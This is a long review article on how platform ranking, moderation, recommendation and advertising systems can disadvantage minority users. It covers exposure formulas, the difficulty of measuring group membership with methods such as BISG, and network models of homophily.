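# Algorithmic bias against minority users of online platforms: what the research shows

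## How platform algorithms can disadvantage a minority

Social networks, video sites, marketplaces and job boards hold more material than anyone could look through, so the companies that run them use software to choose what each person sees. Software also searches for posts that break the company's rules, suggests people to follow and decides who sees which advertisement. Algorithmic bias against minority users occurs when these systems tend to add to the disadvantage of people whose group is smaller, or has less power, in the society or on the platform: ethnic, racial, religious and linguistic minorities, sexual and gender minorities, and disabled people. This can happen without anyone intending it. A system with no record of who is Black, deaf or Muslim can still show those people's posts to fewer readers, because it responds to things that correlate with group membership, such as dialect,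 subject matter or follower count.

### What happens to a post

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes four rounds of selection that a post goes through before it reaches a user's screen. First, moderation software removes or flags posts that violate the platform's rules. Next, the platform narrows what may be millions of remaining posts to about 500 candidates that might interest that user. A ranking model then scores each candidate, mostly on how likely the user is to react to it. Last, a re-ranking step adjusts the list as a whole, for instance by breaking up a run of posts from a single creator.

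Real systems are more complicated. X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of its code, and in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished timeline. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers' accounts that match the user's interests. Filters before and after ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, so moderation can still remove a post that has passed earlier filters and earned a high score. The remaining posts appear among advertisements and boxes of recommendations.

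The ranking score is a weighted sum. Brown reproduces a simplified example, in which P stands for an estimated probability:

value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Here a 5% chance that the user will share the post adds half a point, as much as a 50% chance of a like. The probabilities of likes, comments and shares are forecasts, which can be more or less accurate, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) makes this point about the weights on X. When X published new weights in August 2026, the one for replies had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. A change like that shifts reach from one kind of post to another, so it may also shift reach between the groups that write them, even though the formula doesn't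 include any group.

X's 2023 formula also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". An analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute described this as a benefit because it lets people improve their own feeds. But where many viewers are hostile to a group, a model can learn to predict that they will dismiss the group's posts, and those posts then score lower.

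A platform predicts how a user will react to a post from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Past behaviour counts most, according to Brown, but platforms usually also consider who follows whom and attributes such as age, gender, location and language. A user from a small group may have few similar users, which leaves the platform with little data for its predictions.

Early reactions can also determine whether a post spreads beyond its first viewers. The simulated video platform in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) shows each video to a random audience of roughly 200 to 500 and releases it more widely only if more than 15% engage. These figures are design assumptions, not measurements of any real platform, but they illustrate how such a rule can disadvantage a minority. Suppose a video engages 60% of viewers from its creator's own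 group and 10% of everyone else. If the group makes up 5% of the audience, overall engagement is 12.5%, and the video is not released more widely. At these rates, the group has to make up more than 10% of the audience for the video to spread. Even if every viewer in a 5% group engaged, overall engagement would be only 14.5%, still below the threshold. A platform that first showed the video to people likely to enjoy it would avoid this particular problem.

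Separate algorithms choose the friend suggestions and advertisements shown beside the feed, but their choices also affect the feed. After Facebook introduced its "People You May Know" feature, users formed many more connections and many more triangles, in which two friends of one person are also friends with each other. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) mentions this case in arguing that researchers should treat moderation, search, recommendation and advertising auctions as parts of one system that allocates visibility. Developers often build and test these parts separately, but users' reactions feed back into the whole system.

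Researchers cannot check for bias simply by reading the code that platforms have published so far. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's 2025 system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release, and the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Even where the logic is visible, the numbers used in operation may not be. By default, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, but X can set another value. That value matters a good deal to a creator with few followers, who depends on reaching people who don't follow them. X has since replaced the 2025 system. The trade outlet PPC Land reported that the January 2026 code uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the language model Grok-1. A transformer stores what it has learned as millions of numbers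 rather than as rules a reader could check, so researchers mostly have to infer bias from its inputs and outputs.

### Where minority users can lose

Platform algorithms can disadvantage the same person both as a viewer and as a creator or seller. As a viewer, a minority user may get poor recommendations or search results. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a review of computing research, quotes someone in a lesbian partnership who searched for lesbian weddings and was sick of seeing straight ones. As a creator or seller, the same user may reach few people and so earn little. Some platforms use software that scans titles and text to decide which videos may carry advertising. This software can penalise words with more than one meaning, and Shelby and colleagues report that the losses fall disproportionately on queer and transgender creators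 and creators of colour.

Automated moderation can harm minority users by removing their harmless posts (over-moderation) or by leaving up posts that abuse them (under-moderation). Classifiers that rate text for toxicity have tended to give worse scores to text that merely mentions disability or gay and transgender identities. If a platform removes everything above a certain toxicity score, lowering that threshold will catch more abuse but also remove more innocent posts. A minority can easily suffer both harms at once, since its members use words that abusers also use about them. Evidence of wrongful removal is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform protects users from abuse, and a remedy for one problem may well worsen the other.

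Advertising can also disadvantage minority users who are looking for a home, a job or a loan. When advertisers target housing advertisements by race, minority home-seekers have fewer homes to choose from. Ad delivery, in which the platform chooses who within the advertiser's selected audience sees an advertisement, can have the same effect even if the advertiser wanted everyone to see it. People disadvantaged in this way will rarely find out, because they don't know which advertisements they weren't shown.

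### Kinds of harm

Shelby and colleagues sort harms into five types by what happens to people. They drew these types from 172 sources, after finding 85 articles in the main database of computing literature, adding 125 sources through citations, targeted searches and their own networks, and dropping 38.

Representational harm occurs when a system reproduces demeaning or false beliefs about a group, or leaves the group out. In a well-known 2013 study, Latanya Sweeney found that searches for first names common among Black Americans brought up a greater share of advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs, housing or income. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others. In a 2020 study of speech recognition, for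 example, the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Interpersonal harms include loss of privacy, loss of control over one's own life, and harassment that a system's features make possible. The last type, social-system harm, affects a whole society's knowledge, culture, politics, economy or environment.

One incident can involve several types of harm. If software removes a disabled creator's video for mentioning disability, the removal demeans disabled people, costs the creator money and gives them a worse service than others get. Around 80% of the articles in the review described more than one type of harm. The taxonomy is useful as a checklist, but the figure of 172 is the number of publications, not proven injuries, and the review doesn't estimate how common any harm is. Shelby and colleagues finished collecting articles in July 2022 and acknowledge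 that the literature leans towards Eurocentric views and leaves out the work of community advocates.

*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026), a conceptual paper about Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, examines how one harm leads to the next. It defines algorithmic cultural marginalisation as a cumulative process that reduces a language's visibility, usefulness, distinctiveness or capacity to produce new knowledge, and names four mechanisms. The first is representational asymmetry, in which training data cover some languages, and some varieties within a language, far better than others. The second is functional exclusion, in which people cannot complete a task reliably in their own language. The third is homogenising transformation, in which a model rewrites a text and keeps its meaning but removes dialect words, kinship terms or forms of politeness.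 The fourth is recursive marginalisation, in which speakers who have switched to Mandarin or English write less Hakka, and normalised machine text may replace what they would have written, leaving later systems with poorer training material.

The four can operate together and need not come in that order. Chang writes about language models, not social media feeds, and puts forward eight propositions for others to test. The paper does not establish whether there is an effect on Hakka yet, or how large it is. Chang does clearly explain how a technical gap might turn into a social one, and where somebody could interrupt the process.

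### Disparity, bias and marginalisation

A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Algorithmic bias is the part of that difference that a system's design, training data or objective produces or enlarges. Marginalisation is a group's lasting loss of visibility, opportunity, protection or voice. If posts by Black authors get fewer views than we would expect from their number, that is a disparity, but we do not yet know whether the ranking system caused it or whether it will last.

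An experiment by Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a disparity reflects bias. They used 10,000 posts from 1,000 Twitter/X users who had reported their race, age, gender and other characteristics in a survey. Three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, repeatedly picked 10 posts to recommend out of 100. Given only the text, all three under-represented Black authors, whose share of the recommended posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the posts passed over. The models also favored longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, especially about news and social issues, and some groups write more of those than others do. After Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, sentiment and similar features, the disadvantage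 for Black authors remained statistically significant only with Anthropic's model.

A sceptic about platforms could reasonably argue that this does not clear the other two. The control shows how the disparity arises, but not that it is harmless or fair. If a system favours long, gloomy posts about the news and its users did not ask for that, the preference is part of its design or training, and the resulting inequality counts as algorithmic bias under the definition above. The case is weaker if readers do want more news. An effect that loses statistical significance has also not necessarily disappeared, and one that remains significant may reflect a feature of the language that the researchers did not measure.

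Pagan and colleagues also held the posts fixed and changed the system, which isolates the system's contribution more cleanly. When they gave the models like counts, follower counts and similar figures along with the text, the demographic inequalities generally grew. The posts and authors were the same, so the extra inequality must have come from how the models used the new information. They did not run the experiment on a live platform, so it does not show what users of X or Instagram see.

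Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that repeated decisions about whose claims deserve a hearing accumulate into stable differences in credibility and influence. They propose measuring the gap between the standing people ought to have and the standing they get, and tracking it through successive rounds of ranking and moderation. Because attention is scarce, giving a dominant group unearned credibility can itself leave others with less than they ought to have. On this view, a small bias that recurs every day may do more lasting damage than a large one that a platform corrects within a week. An audit of one day's feed can therefore establish a disparity, and perhaps bias, but establishing marginalisation requires evidence over time.

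Chang warns against circular reasoning. If we define marginalisation as unequal training data, unequal data will "cause" it by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. Chang therefore separates the gap in a system's performance from how speakers respond to it. Even then, bilingual people may switch languages simply because they like to, so only the additional switching caused by poor technical support should count.

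### From a small gap in score to a large gap in attention

Ranking can turn almost nothing into a great deal, because people look mostly at the top of a list. *Equity of Attention* (2018) cites research in which the top results received most of the clicks, often regardless of how relevant they were. Researchers usually approximate this with a formula for exposure, the attention an item can expect at a given position:

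exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

The item in first place has an exposure of 1, the item in third place 0.5 and the item in seventh place 0.33. If a system varies its rankings, an item's exposure is the average exposure of the positions it may occupy, weighted by the probability of each position.

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) applies the formula to six applicants for a software job, three men and three women. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find them suitable. The example concerns gender, but the arithmetic is the same for any two groups.

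| Rank | Group | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Men | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Men | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Women | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Women | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Women | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men have an average relevance of 0.79 and an average exposure of 0.71, compared with 0.76 and 0.39 for the women. The women thus get 45% less exposure for being 4% less relevant. (Singh and Joachims put the shortfall at 30%, but their own formula gives 45%, whatever the base of the logarithm.) This happens even though the system has sorted the applicants correctly, from most to least relevant, which is the order that serves employers best.

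The relevance scores themselves may also reflect prejudice. Singh and Joachims point out in a footnote that the whole gap of 0.03 could come from 3% of employers being prejudiced against women. The ranking would then extend the effects of a few employers' prejudice to every search, including searches by unprejudiced employers.

The formula is an approximation. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) discusses research finding that visually striking items draw more attention than their position predicts. People may also scroll through a video feed quite differently from a page of job applicants. A platform can replace the formula's estimates by running experiments to measure how much attention each position gets. The magnification remains as long as attention falls steeply with rank.

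### The choice of benchmark

Judging 0.39 to be too low requires a benchmark, the exposure the women would have without bias. Singh and Joachims offer three and do not claim that any is right for every case. The simplest is equal average exposure for both groups, which in the example would be 0.55 each. A platform could achieve this by putting the men first half the time and the women first the other half. The second makes exposure proportional to relevance, which gives the men 0.56 and the women 0.54. The third requires each group's clicks to be proportional to its relevance.

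In this example the benchmarks hardly differ, and the actual ranking is far from all of them. In other cases the benchmarks differ more. If the women's relevance scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would still require treating both groups the same, and employers would find an unsuitable applicant in roughly every second place. Exposure in proportion to relevance avoids this, but it accepts the relevance scores at face value, including any prejudice they reflect. Choosing between the two requires first deciding how far to trust the scores.

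Researchers studying social media face a similar choice, often with less information about relevance. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a platform's creators, writes 6% of its posts and receives 5% of its views. It gets half the views expected from its share of creators, but 83% of those expected from its share of posts. Both figures are correct, though the platform's critics are likely to quote the first and its lawyers the second. The first measures whether the group's creators reach as large an audience as others do, and the second measures how their posts fare once published.

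Neither comparison is safe to use alone. The comparison with creators attributes the effect of the group's lower posting rate to the platform, which may not have caused it. The comparison with posts takes the group's 6% share of posts as given, but the platform may have reduced that share. Moderation may have wrongly removed some of the group's posts before anyone counted them, and some creators may have kept their accounts but posted less and less after months without readers. Either would lower the share of views the group needs to look fairly treated.

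## Which groups are studied and how membership is measured

Researchers need to know who belongs to a group to calculate its share of creators, posts or views. Platform data seldom record this, so researchers tend to study the groups they can identify most easily. Most of the published evidence therefore concerns a few groups in a few places.

### What platform audits cover

An algorithm audit is a study that feeds a system chosen inputs, or collects its outputs, to find harmful behaviour. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2025) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of platforms that the public can use directly. They searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for papers published up to the end of 2024. They narrowed the 3,590 results to 280 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 176 by reading the full texts. Two of them coded each paper for platform, country, language,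 method and the groups it examined, and they agreed on the language in 80% of cases and on the groups in all cases. Their search terms were in English, but trial searches in six other languages found no more audits. The review excludes investigations by journalists and campaign groups because it covers only peer-reviewed work.

Only 46 of the 176 audits examined a group attribute. Of these, 38 examined gender, 17 race or ethnicity, and 17 age. Five considered people's socio-economic situation, four nationality, three sexuality and three religion. Urman and colleagues listed every attribute they came across, and disability was not among them.

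The categories were often crude. Of the 38 gender audits, 32 divided people into men and women, so they could not have detected a disadvantage for non-binary users. Five of the 17 race audits also used two categories, such as white and non-white. If a platform gave Asian creators more exposure than white creators and Black creators less, comparing white with non-white creators might show no difference.

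The audits covered the United States most often, in 100 cases, followed by Germany, the next most common country, in 24. About 75% covered content in English. Five covered Chinese and none covered Hindi, which has some 600 million speakers. Google Search was examined in 67 audits, YouTube in 31, TikTok in five and Instagram in two.

Audits that support the general claim that platforms disadvantage "minorities" largely use American racial categories and study search engines. The lack of findings about Muslims in India or deaf people on TikTok mostly means that few researchers have looked. Repeated audits of the same service allow researchers to check each other's results, but those results may not hold elsewhere. Urman and colleagues point out that the same algorithm can behave differently in another country because it has different content to choose from.

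The gap in evidence may also lead platforms to treat users unequally. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) argues that Western academics generally set the agenda for audits, so when companies fixed some of the biases that audits exposed, the improvements probably went mainly to Western users. Some audits depart from this agenda, such as those testing whether recommender systems favour American or English-language content.

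### What other reviews add

Reviews with a different scope fill some of these gaps. Clausen, Frischlich and Mayer (2026), in *Social media platforms and the spreading of hate speech*, found 145 studies of hate speech against sexual and gender minorities, a group the audits barely cover. Of these studies, 54% covered English, 26% Spanish and 24% Tamil. Many reuse the same datasets, for instance because conference organisers set several teams the same task. The number of papers therefore overstates the independent evidence, even though the range of languages seems broader. Most of the studies concern the detection of hate speech, not how platforms rank or spread it. Of the 53 that used YouTube data, only two analysed the videos or their sound, and the rest analysed the comments. Only four of the 145 considered people who belong to more than one targeted group.

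*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 studies of how recommender systems affect users and markets. It sorts the studies by method and by outcome, one of which is inequality, but not by who was affected. A reader can learn from such a review whether a system concentrates attention, but not easily whether minority users are the ones who lose it. *AI-Generated Visual Disinformation and Digital Equity* (Putri, 2026), a short review, does focus on marginalised communities, but mainly covers fake imagery.

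Which groups researchers study depends largely on the available data. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) observes that researchers usually define groups by the attributes a dataset happens to contain. The three datasets used in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) include attributes such as gender (in two categories), age, occupation, academic degree and country, but not race. Combining three attributes at a time left some subgroups with only one or two people, too few to support any conclusion. According to *Software Fairness* (2022), the wider literature on fair software focuses mostly on age, race and gender for a similar reason, and fewer than 2.5% of studies consider religion.

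### Ways of assigning people to groups

The best way to find out which group people belong to is to ask them. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) calls self-reported data the gold standard for race and ethnicity, and warns that official records may offer too few options or rely on someone else's report. Surveys can also ask about sexuality, religion or disability, but people who fear the consequences of answering honestly may well decline to take part.

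Voter files provide self-reported race on a much larger scale. Auditors can use names from these files to build advertising audiences whose race is known. But only a few US states, including Florida and North Carolina, record race in their files, and the files cover only registered voters.

Platforms also have their own demographic labels for users. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, report that LinkedIn invites members to state their demographic details and infers age from graduation dates and gender from first names. Airbnb has people judge users' race from their names and photographs. Platforms' labels can be wrong or missing, and Google cannot label some of its users.

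A judgement from a photograph records how someone looks to a stranger, which may differ from how that person identifies. This is an advantage for some questions. If hosts turn guests away because they look Black, for example, perceived race is closer to the cause than self-reported race. Researchers who have only the text of a post may treat African American English as a sign of a Black author, but this measures how the post is written. It works for testing whether software penalises the dialect, but is much less suitable for counting Black authors, since many of them write some or all of their posts in standard English.

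### Estimating race from a surname and an address

When no label exists, American researchers most often turn to Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, set out the method. It starts with two facts about a person: the racial make-up of everyone with the same surname, from a Census Bureau table, and the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. For each racial group it calculates a score:

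score = (group's share of the neighbourhood × group's share of the surname) ÷ group's share of the country

Both shares already reflect how common the group is nationally, so the division keeps this from being counted twice. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores then turns them into probabilities that add up to 100%.

Suppose a country is 20% Black and 80% white, and that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. For a person with that surname in a neighbourhood that is half Black and half white, the Black score is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 and the white score is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The probability that this person is Black is 1.5 ÷ 1.75, or 86%. In a neighbourhood that is 10% Black and 90% white, the scores for the same surname are 0.3 and 0.45, and the probability falls to 40%. A researcher who assigns everyone to their most likely group will count the person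 in the first neighbourhood as Black and the person in the second as white.

BISG assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race. Dasanaike and Imai note that this assumption can fail. For example, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans share a single census category but often have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

The surname table also has gaps. The latest version, released in April 2026, lists 156,620 surnames but omits those with fewer than 100 bearers, which excludes about 10% of the population. For these people, BISG's estimate is just the racial and ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood. In Florida and North Carolina, 16–18% of Asian voters and 10–12% of Hispanic voters have unlisted surnames, compared with 6–11% of white voters.

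Few other countries publish such tables, but language models can now infer group membership without them. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested models on full names and locations from US voter files. The best model identified race correctly in up to 83.8% of cases, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG with extra name data.

### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

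Suppose two groups of equal size have true average exposures of 60 and 40, and a researcher mislabels 20% of each group at random. The average exposure is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 for people labeled as the first group and 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 for people labeled as the second. The mislabeling alone reduces the measured gap from 20 to 12.

Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, prove a general version of this for when researchers assign each person to the more likely of two groups. The gap shrinks by a fraction equal to the sum of the two labels' error rates, here 20% + 20% = 40%. An auditor who knew the error rates could reverse the calculation and recover the true gap. But the proof applies within a single area and assumes that names make no difference to the outcome once race and area are known. That assumption may not hold on a platform that displays names. If viewers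 avoid creators with distinctively Black names, BISG will correctly label the people who suffer most, so the measured gap may be too large.

Real errors also vary with race and wealth. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) reports that in North Carolina the surname-and-address method (BISG) failed to recognise 7.5% of white voters, 29.1% of Black voters and 36.2% of Asian voters. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that BISG misclassified about 40% of the state's Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. This happens because, as in the worked example above, an address in a mostly white neighbourhood pulls the estimate towards white. A language model showed no statistically significant trend of this kind.

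When errors in inferring race correlate with wealth, they can produce a measured gap between groups that are actually equal. Suppose 100 white creators have an average exposure of 50, and 100 Black creators also average 50, with the richer half averaging 60 and the poorer half 40. If the method labels all the richer Black creators as white, the measured averages become 53 for white creators and 40 for Black creators. With other numbers, the same error could hide a real gap. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race made some disparities look too small and others too large, though it could still help show which group was worse off.

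They study audits that run two advertisements to the same audience at the same time and compare who sees each one. They prove that, under their assumptions, using inferred race in these audits cannot create a false difference between the two advertisements but makes a real one look smaller. To estimate the size of this effect, they applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters, accepting a label when its probability exceeded 50%, the threshold that Meta also uses. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black. At these rates, a true gap of 20 between Black and white users would appear as a gap of about 7, even if the errors were otherwise random.

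Imana and colleagues then simulated advertisements with known amounts of bias. With an audience of 10,000, of whom about 650 saw each advertisement, the uncorrected audit missed bias that cut delivery to Black users by between 8% and 26% and raised delivery to white users by the same percentage. The audit detected the bias in these cases after they estimated how the labelling errors carried over to the people who saw the advertisements and adjusted the totals. A larger audience also helped, as did a stricter threshold of 70%, which lowered the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38% but excluded everyone whose name and address gave a weaker signal.

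The correction treats the error rates as exactly known, handles only two groups, and assumes that the platform's algorithm responds to people's true race rather than to the clues BISG uses. No one has yet tested it on a live platform. Even so, if a small audit of this type relies on inferred race, finding no bias is weak evidence that there is none, and any bias it does find is probably understated.

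Keeping each person's group probabilities, instead of assigning the person to a single group, avoids some of the error. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned every Florida voter to a single race, they overestimated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities underestimated it by 1.4 points. But advertising auditors have to decide whom to put in the audience, and the platform reports only how many people saw the advertisement. They therefore cannot use each person's probabilities to calculate the result.

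### Measuring bias without exposing people

More accurate labels of group membership would improve audits, but the methods that produce them would also make it easier to single people out, for example by listing a sect's members. The best model in Dasanaike's tests identified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon from their names and regions, but only 64% of voters across seven religious sects. Using only names, it distinguished members of India's Scheduled Castes from members of its Scheduled Tribes in 129 of 130 cases. Dasanaike presents the method as a way to do research in countries such as France, which bans the collection of racial and ethnic data.

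*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) says that inferring gender from names or profile pictures is not good practice, because it is error-prone and takes away people's control over their own identities. A wrong guess can insult a transgender person, and a correct one can put them in danger. Imana and colleagues also note that inferred attributes can count as personal data under the EU's data protection rules, in which case using them may require consent.

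A platform with no record of users' race cannot directly check whether it disadvantages Black users. Researchers still need sensitive data of this kind to test methods designed to improve fairness without it. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025), for example, trains its system without users' gender but uses their gender to test whether the system has become fairer.

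Platforms can reduce the privacy risks of measuring group membership by asking for volunteers, as LinkedIn and Meta have done, or by analysing the data on users' own devices so that no central list exists, as Apple has. Auditors can avoid classifying real people by creating test accounts that differ only in a suggested trait, such as race or religion. This protects privacy and shows whether the system responds to the difference, but it cannot show how many real users are disadvantaged, or by how much.

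## Mathematical models of minority visibility in social networks

In a mathematical model, researchers assign each person to a group, so they know who belongs to the minority, a term that here refers only to group size. They also decide how people form links and which algorithm ranks them, and they can change one of these at a time, which outsiders cannot do on a real platform. Most of the models below test whether the smaller of two groups loses visibility even when its members are as active and appealing as anyone else and the algorithm has no information about groups.

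### How a small group loses links

Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, built a model that much of the later work extends. A network grows as newcomers join and link to people who are already there. Newcomers prefer people with many links, a tendency called preferential attachment. They also prefer people from their own group, which is called homophily. A number h, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. At 0.5 newcomers ignore group membership, and at 1 they link only within their own group. The chance that a newcomer links to a particular person is:

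chance = (h × that person's links) ÷ (the same product added up over everyone)

For anyone outside the newcomer's group, 1 − h takes the place of h.

Suppose a network has eight majority and two minority members with two links each, and the homophily parameter h is 0.8. For a majority newcomer, the majority members have a combined weight of 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 and the minority members 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the newcomer links to the minority with a probability of 0.8 ÷ 13.6, or 5.9%. For a minority newcomer, the two groups have equal weight (0.2 × 16 = 3.2 and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2), so the probability is 50%. If 80% of newcomers belong to the majority, the minority gets 0.8 × 5.9% + 0.2 × 50% = 14.7% of new links, although it makes up 20% of the population.

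The result depends on h, but not in a straight line:

| h | Majority newcomer links to minority | Minority newcomer links to minority | Minority's share of new links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 5.9% | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 50% | 14.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 69.2% | 16.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The minority's loss of visibility disappears when homophily is 0.5, because newcomers ignore group membership, and when it is 1, because each group gets all the links from its own newcomers, who arrive in proportion to its size. Between these values, the minority loses links from most of the majority's newcomers, while many of its own newcomers still link to the better-connected majority. Below 0.5, people prefer the other group (heterophily), and a small group becomes very popular because the members of a large one prefer to link to it.

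The loss also compounds, since people with fewer links attract fewer newcomers. Solving Karimi and colleagues' equations for the same group sizes and h = 0.8 shows the minority's share of new links falling from 14.7% to 12.4% as the network grows. If a majority member and a minority member both joined when the network was a hundredth of its present size, the majority member now has about 11 times as many links as when they joined, and the minority member about 6 times as many. The gap is therefore widest among the best-connected people, who are the ones a ranking displays.

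Complete separation restores the minority's share of links, but it also stops news from passing between the groups. When Karimi and colleagues simulated news spreading along the links of 2,000 people, it took far longer to cross from one group to the other once h reached 0.9, and it never crossed at h = 1.

Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi (2024), in *Stronger together?*, left out preferential attachment and asked what happens when only the minority becomes more homophilic. Take a network of 1,000 people in which the minority numbers 200. If the minority's homophily rises by 0.1, each of its members gains about 20 links inside the group and loses 40 outside it. Majority members lose 10 each, so the minority falls a further 10 links behind. If the minority numbers 300, its members gain 30 links and lose 35, but majority members lose 15, so the minority does better by comparison even though everyone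 has fewer links. The turning point is 25% of the network, and Oliveira and colleagues call the situation below it a homophily trap. (In the first example, a minority member loses 40 outside links and not 80 because the model averages the two groups' willingness to form a cross-group link.)

### Who reaches the top of a ranking

*Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) tests two algorithms that do more than count links, using simulated networks of 2,000 people. PageRank, which Google developed for web pages, gives people high scores if other high scorers link to them. Twitter's Who-to-Follow finds accounts that are popular among people close to the user. Links in the simulated networks have a direction, like follows on Twitter, and each group has its own level of homophily. The paper compares the minority's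 share of the top 5%, the top 10% and so on with its share of the whole network.

The minority usually got too few of the top places when the majority was homophilic, and too many when the majority was heterophilic. With a minority of 10%, under-representation began when the majority's homophily reached 0.7, provided the minority's was no higher. Making the list longer hardly helped, since a minority under-represented in the top 5% usually remained so until the list included about 80% of the network. In a statistical analysis of the PageRank results, the majority's homophily accounted for 61% of the explanatory power, the minority's homophily for 31% and the minority's size for 8%.

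Espín-Noboa and colleagues also switched each mechanism off in turn. Preferential attachment alone made scores moderately unequal between individuals but gave both groups their fair share of the top places. Homophily alone created a gap between groups, and the two together made individual scores more unequal than preferential attachment did alone. A platform can therefore give some people much more attention than others without being biased against a minority, though bias is more likely if people also favour their own group.

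When both groups are homophilic, the minority gets its fair share in PageRank rankings only if it is the more homophilic group. The homophily trap, in which a small group falls behind by favoring links among its own members, seems to contradict this result because the two studies use different measures. Oliveira and colleagues count every link a person has, so the count falls when minority users give up many outside contacts for a few inside ones. PageRank scores depend on incoming links only, so minority users raise their own group's scores when they follow each other rather than majority users. Stronger homophily may thus improve a group's ranking while reducing its contacts.

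Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier's *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022), a review that also covers a model of face-to-face gatherings, attributes most of the inequality in connections to the majority's behaviour. Minority users can therefore do little by themselves, and advising them to network more cleverly is unlikely to close the gap.

### When software suggests new connections

The rankings above describe a network at one moment. If people act on an algorithm's suggestions, the network changes, and the algorithm bases its next suggestions on the changed network. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) simulated this loop with five algorithms on networks of 1,000 people, 30% of them in the minority. In each of 30 rounds, everyone accepted the algorithm's top suggestion and dropped one existing link at random, so the number of links stayed the same. The study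 measured visibility as the minority's share of the top 10% of people by PageRank.

| Algorithm | Whom it suggests | Change in the minority's visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised PageRank | People often reached by wandering along links from the user | Usually small, with more large losses than gains |
| Who-to-Follow | Accounts followed by people close to the user | Usually small, with more large losses than gains |
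| Two-hops | Friends of friends | Usually small, with more large losses than gains |
| Common-followed | People who follow the same accounts as the user | Often large, in either direction |
| Node2Vec | People whose surroundings in the network resemble the user's | Smaller and more balanced |

Personalised PageRank, Who-to-Follow and two-hops harmed the minority most when both groups were heterophilic. This finding matters less than it seems to, because the minority in such networks tends to start with more than its share of top places, and part of the harm is the loss of that advantage. Such networks are also unusual. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) describes homophilic networks as the most common case in reality.

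The homophilic networks are more like most platforms. When both groups had a homophily of 0.8, the same three algorithms directed more links to the majority and pushed minority members out of the top 10%. When the minority's homophily was 0.9 and the majority's was 0.7, the algorithms increased links within the minority, which could raise its visibility. A fairly small difference in how people choose their contacts can therefore reverse an algorithm's effect on a group.

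Group size also mattered, but its effect varied. When the majority was heterophilic, small minorities generally lost more visibility than large ones. When both groups were homophilic, the three algorithms reduced visibility more for larger minorities, whereas common-followed and Node2Vec helped larger minorities more. *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021) also simulated repeated suggestions. According to Ferrara and colleagues, it found that a minority's homophily affects how fast its exposure diverges from the majority's, while its size affects how far the two diverge.

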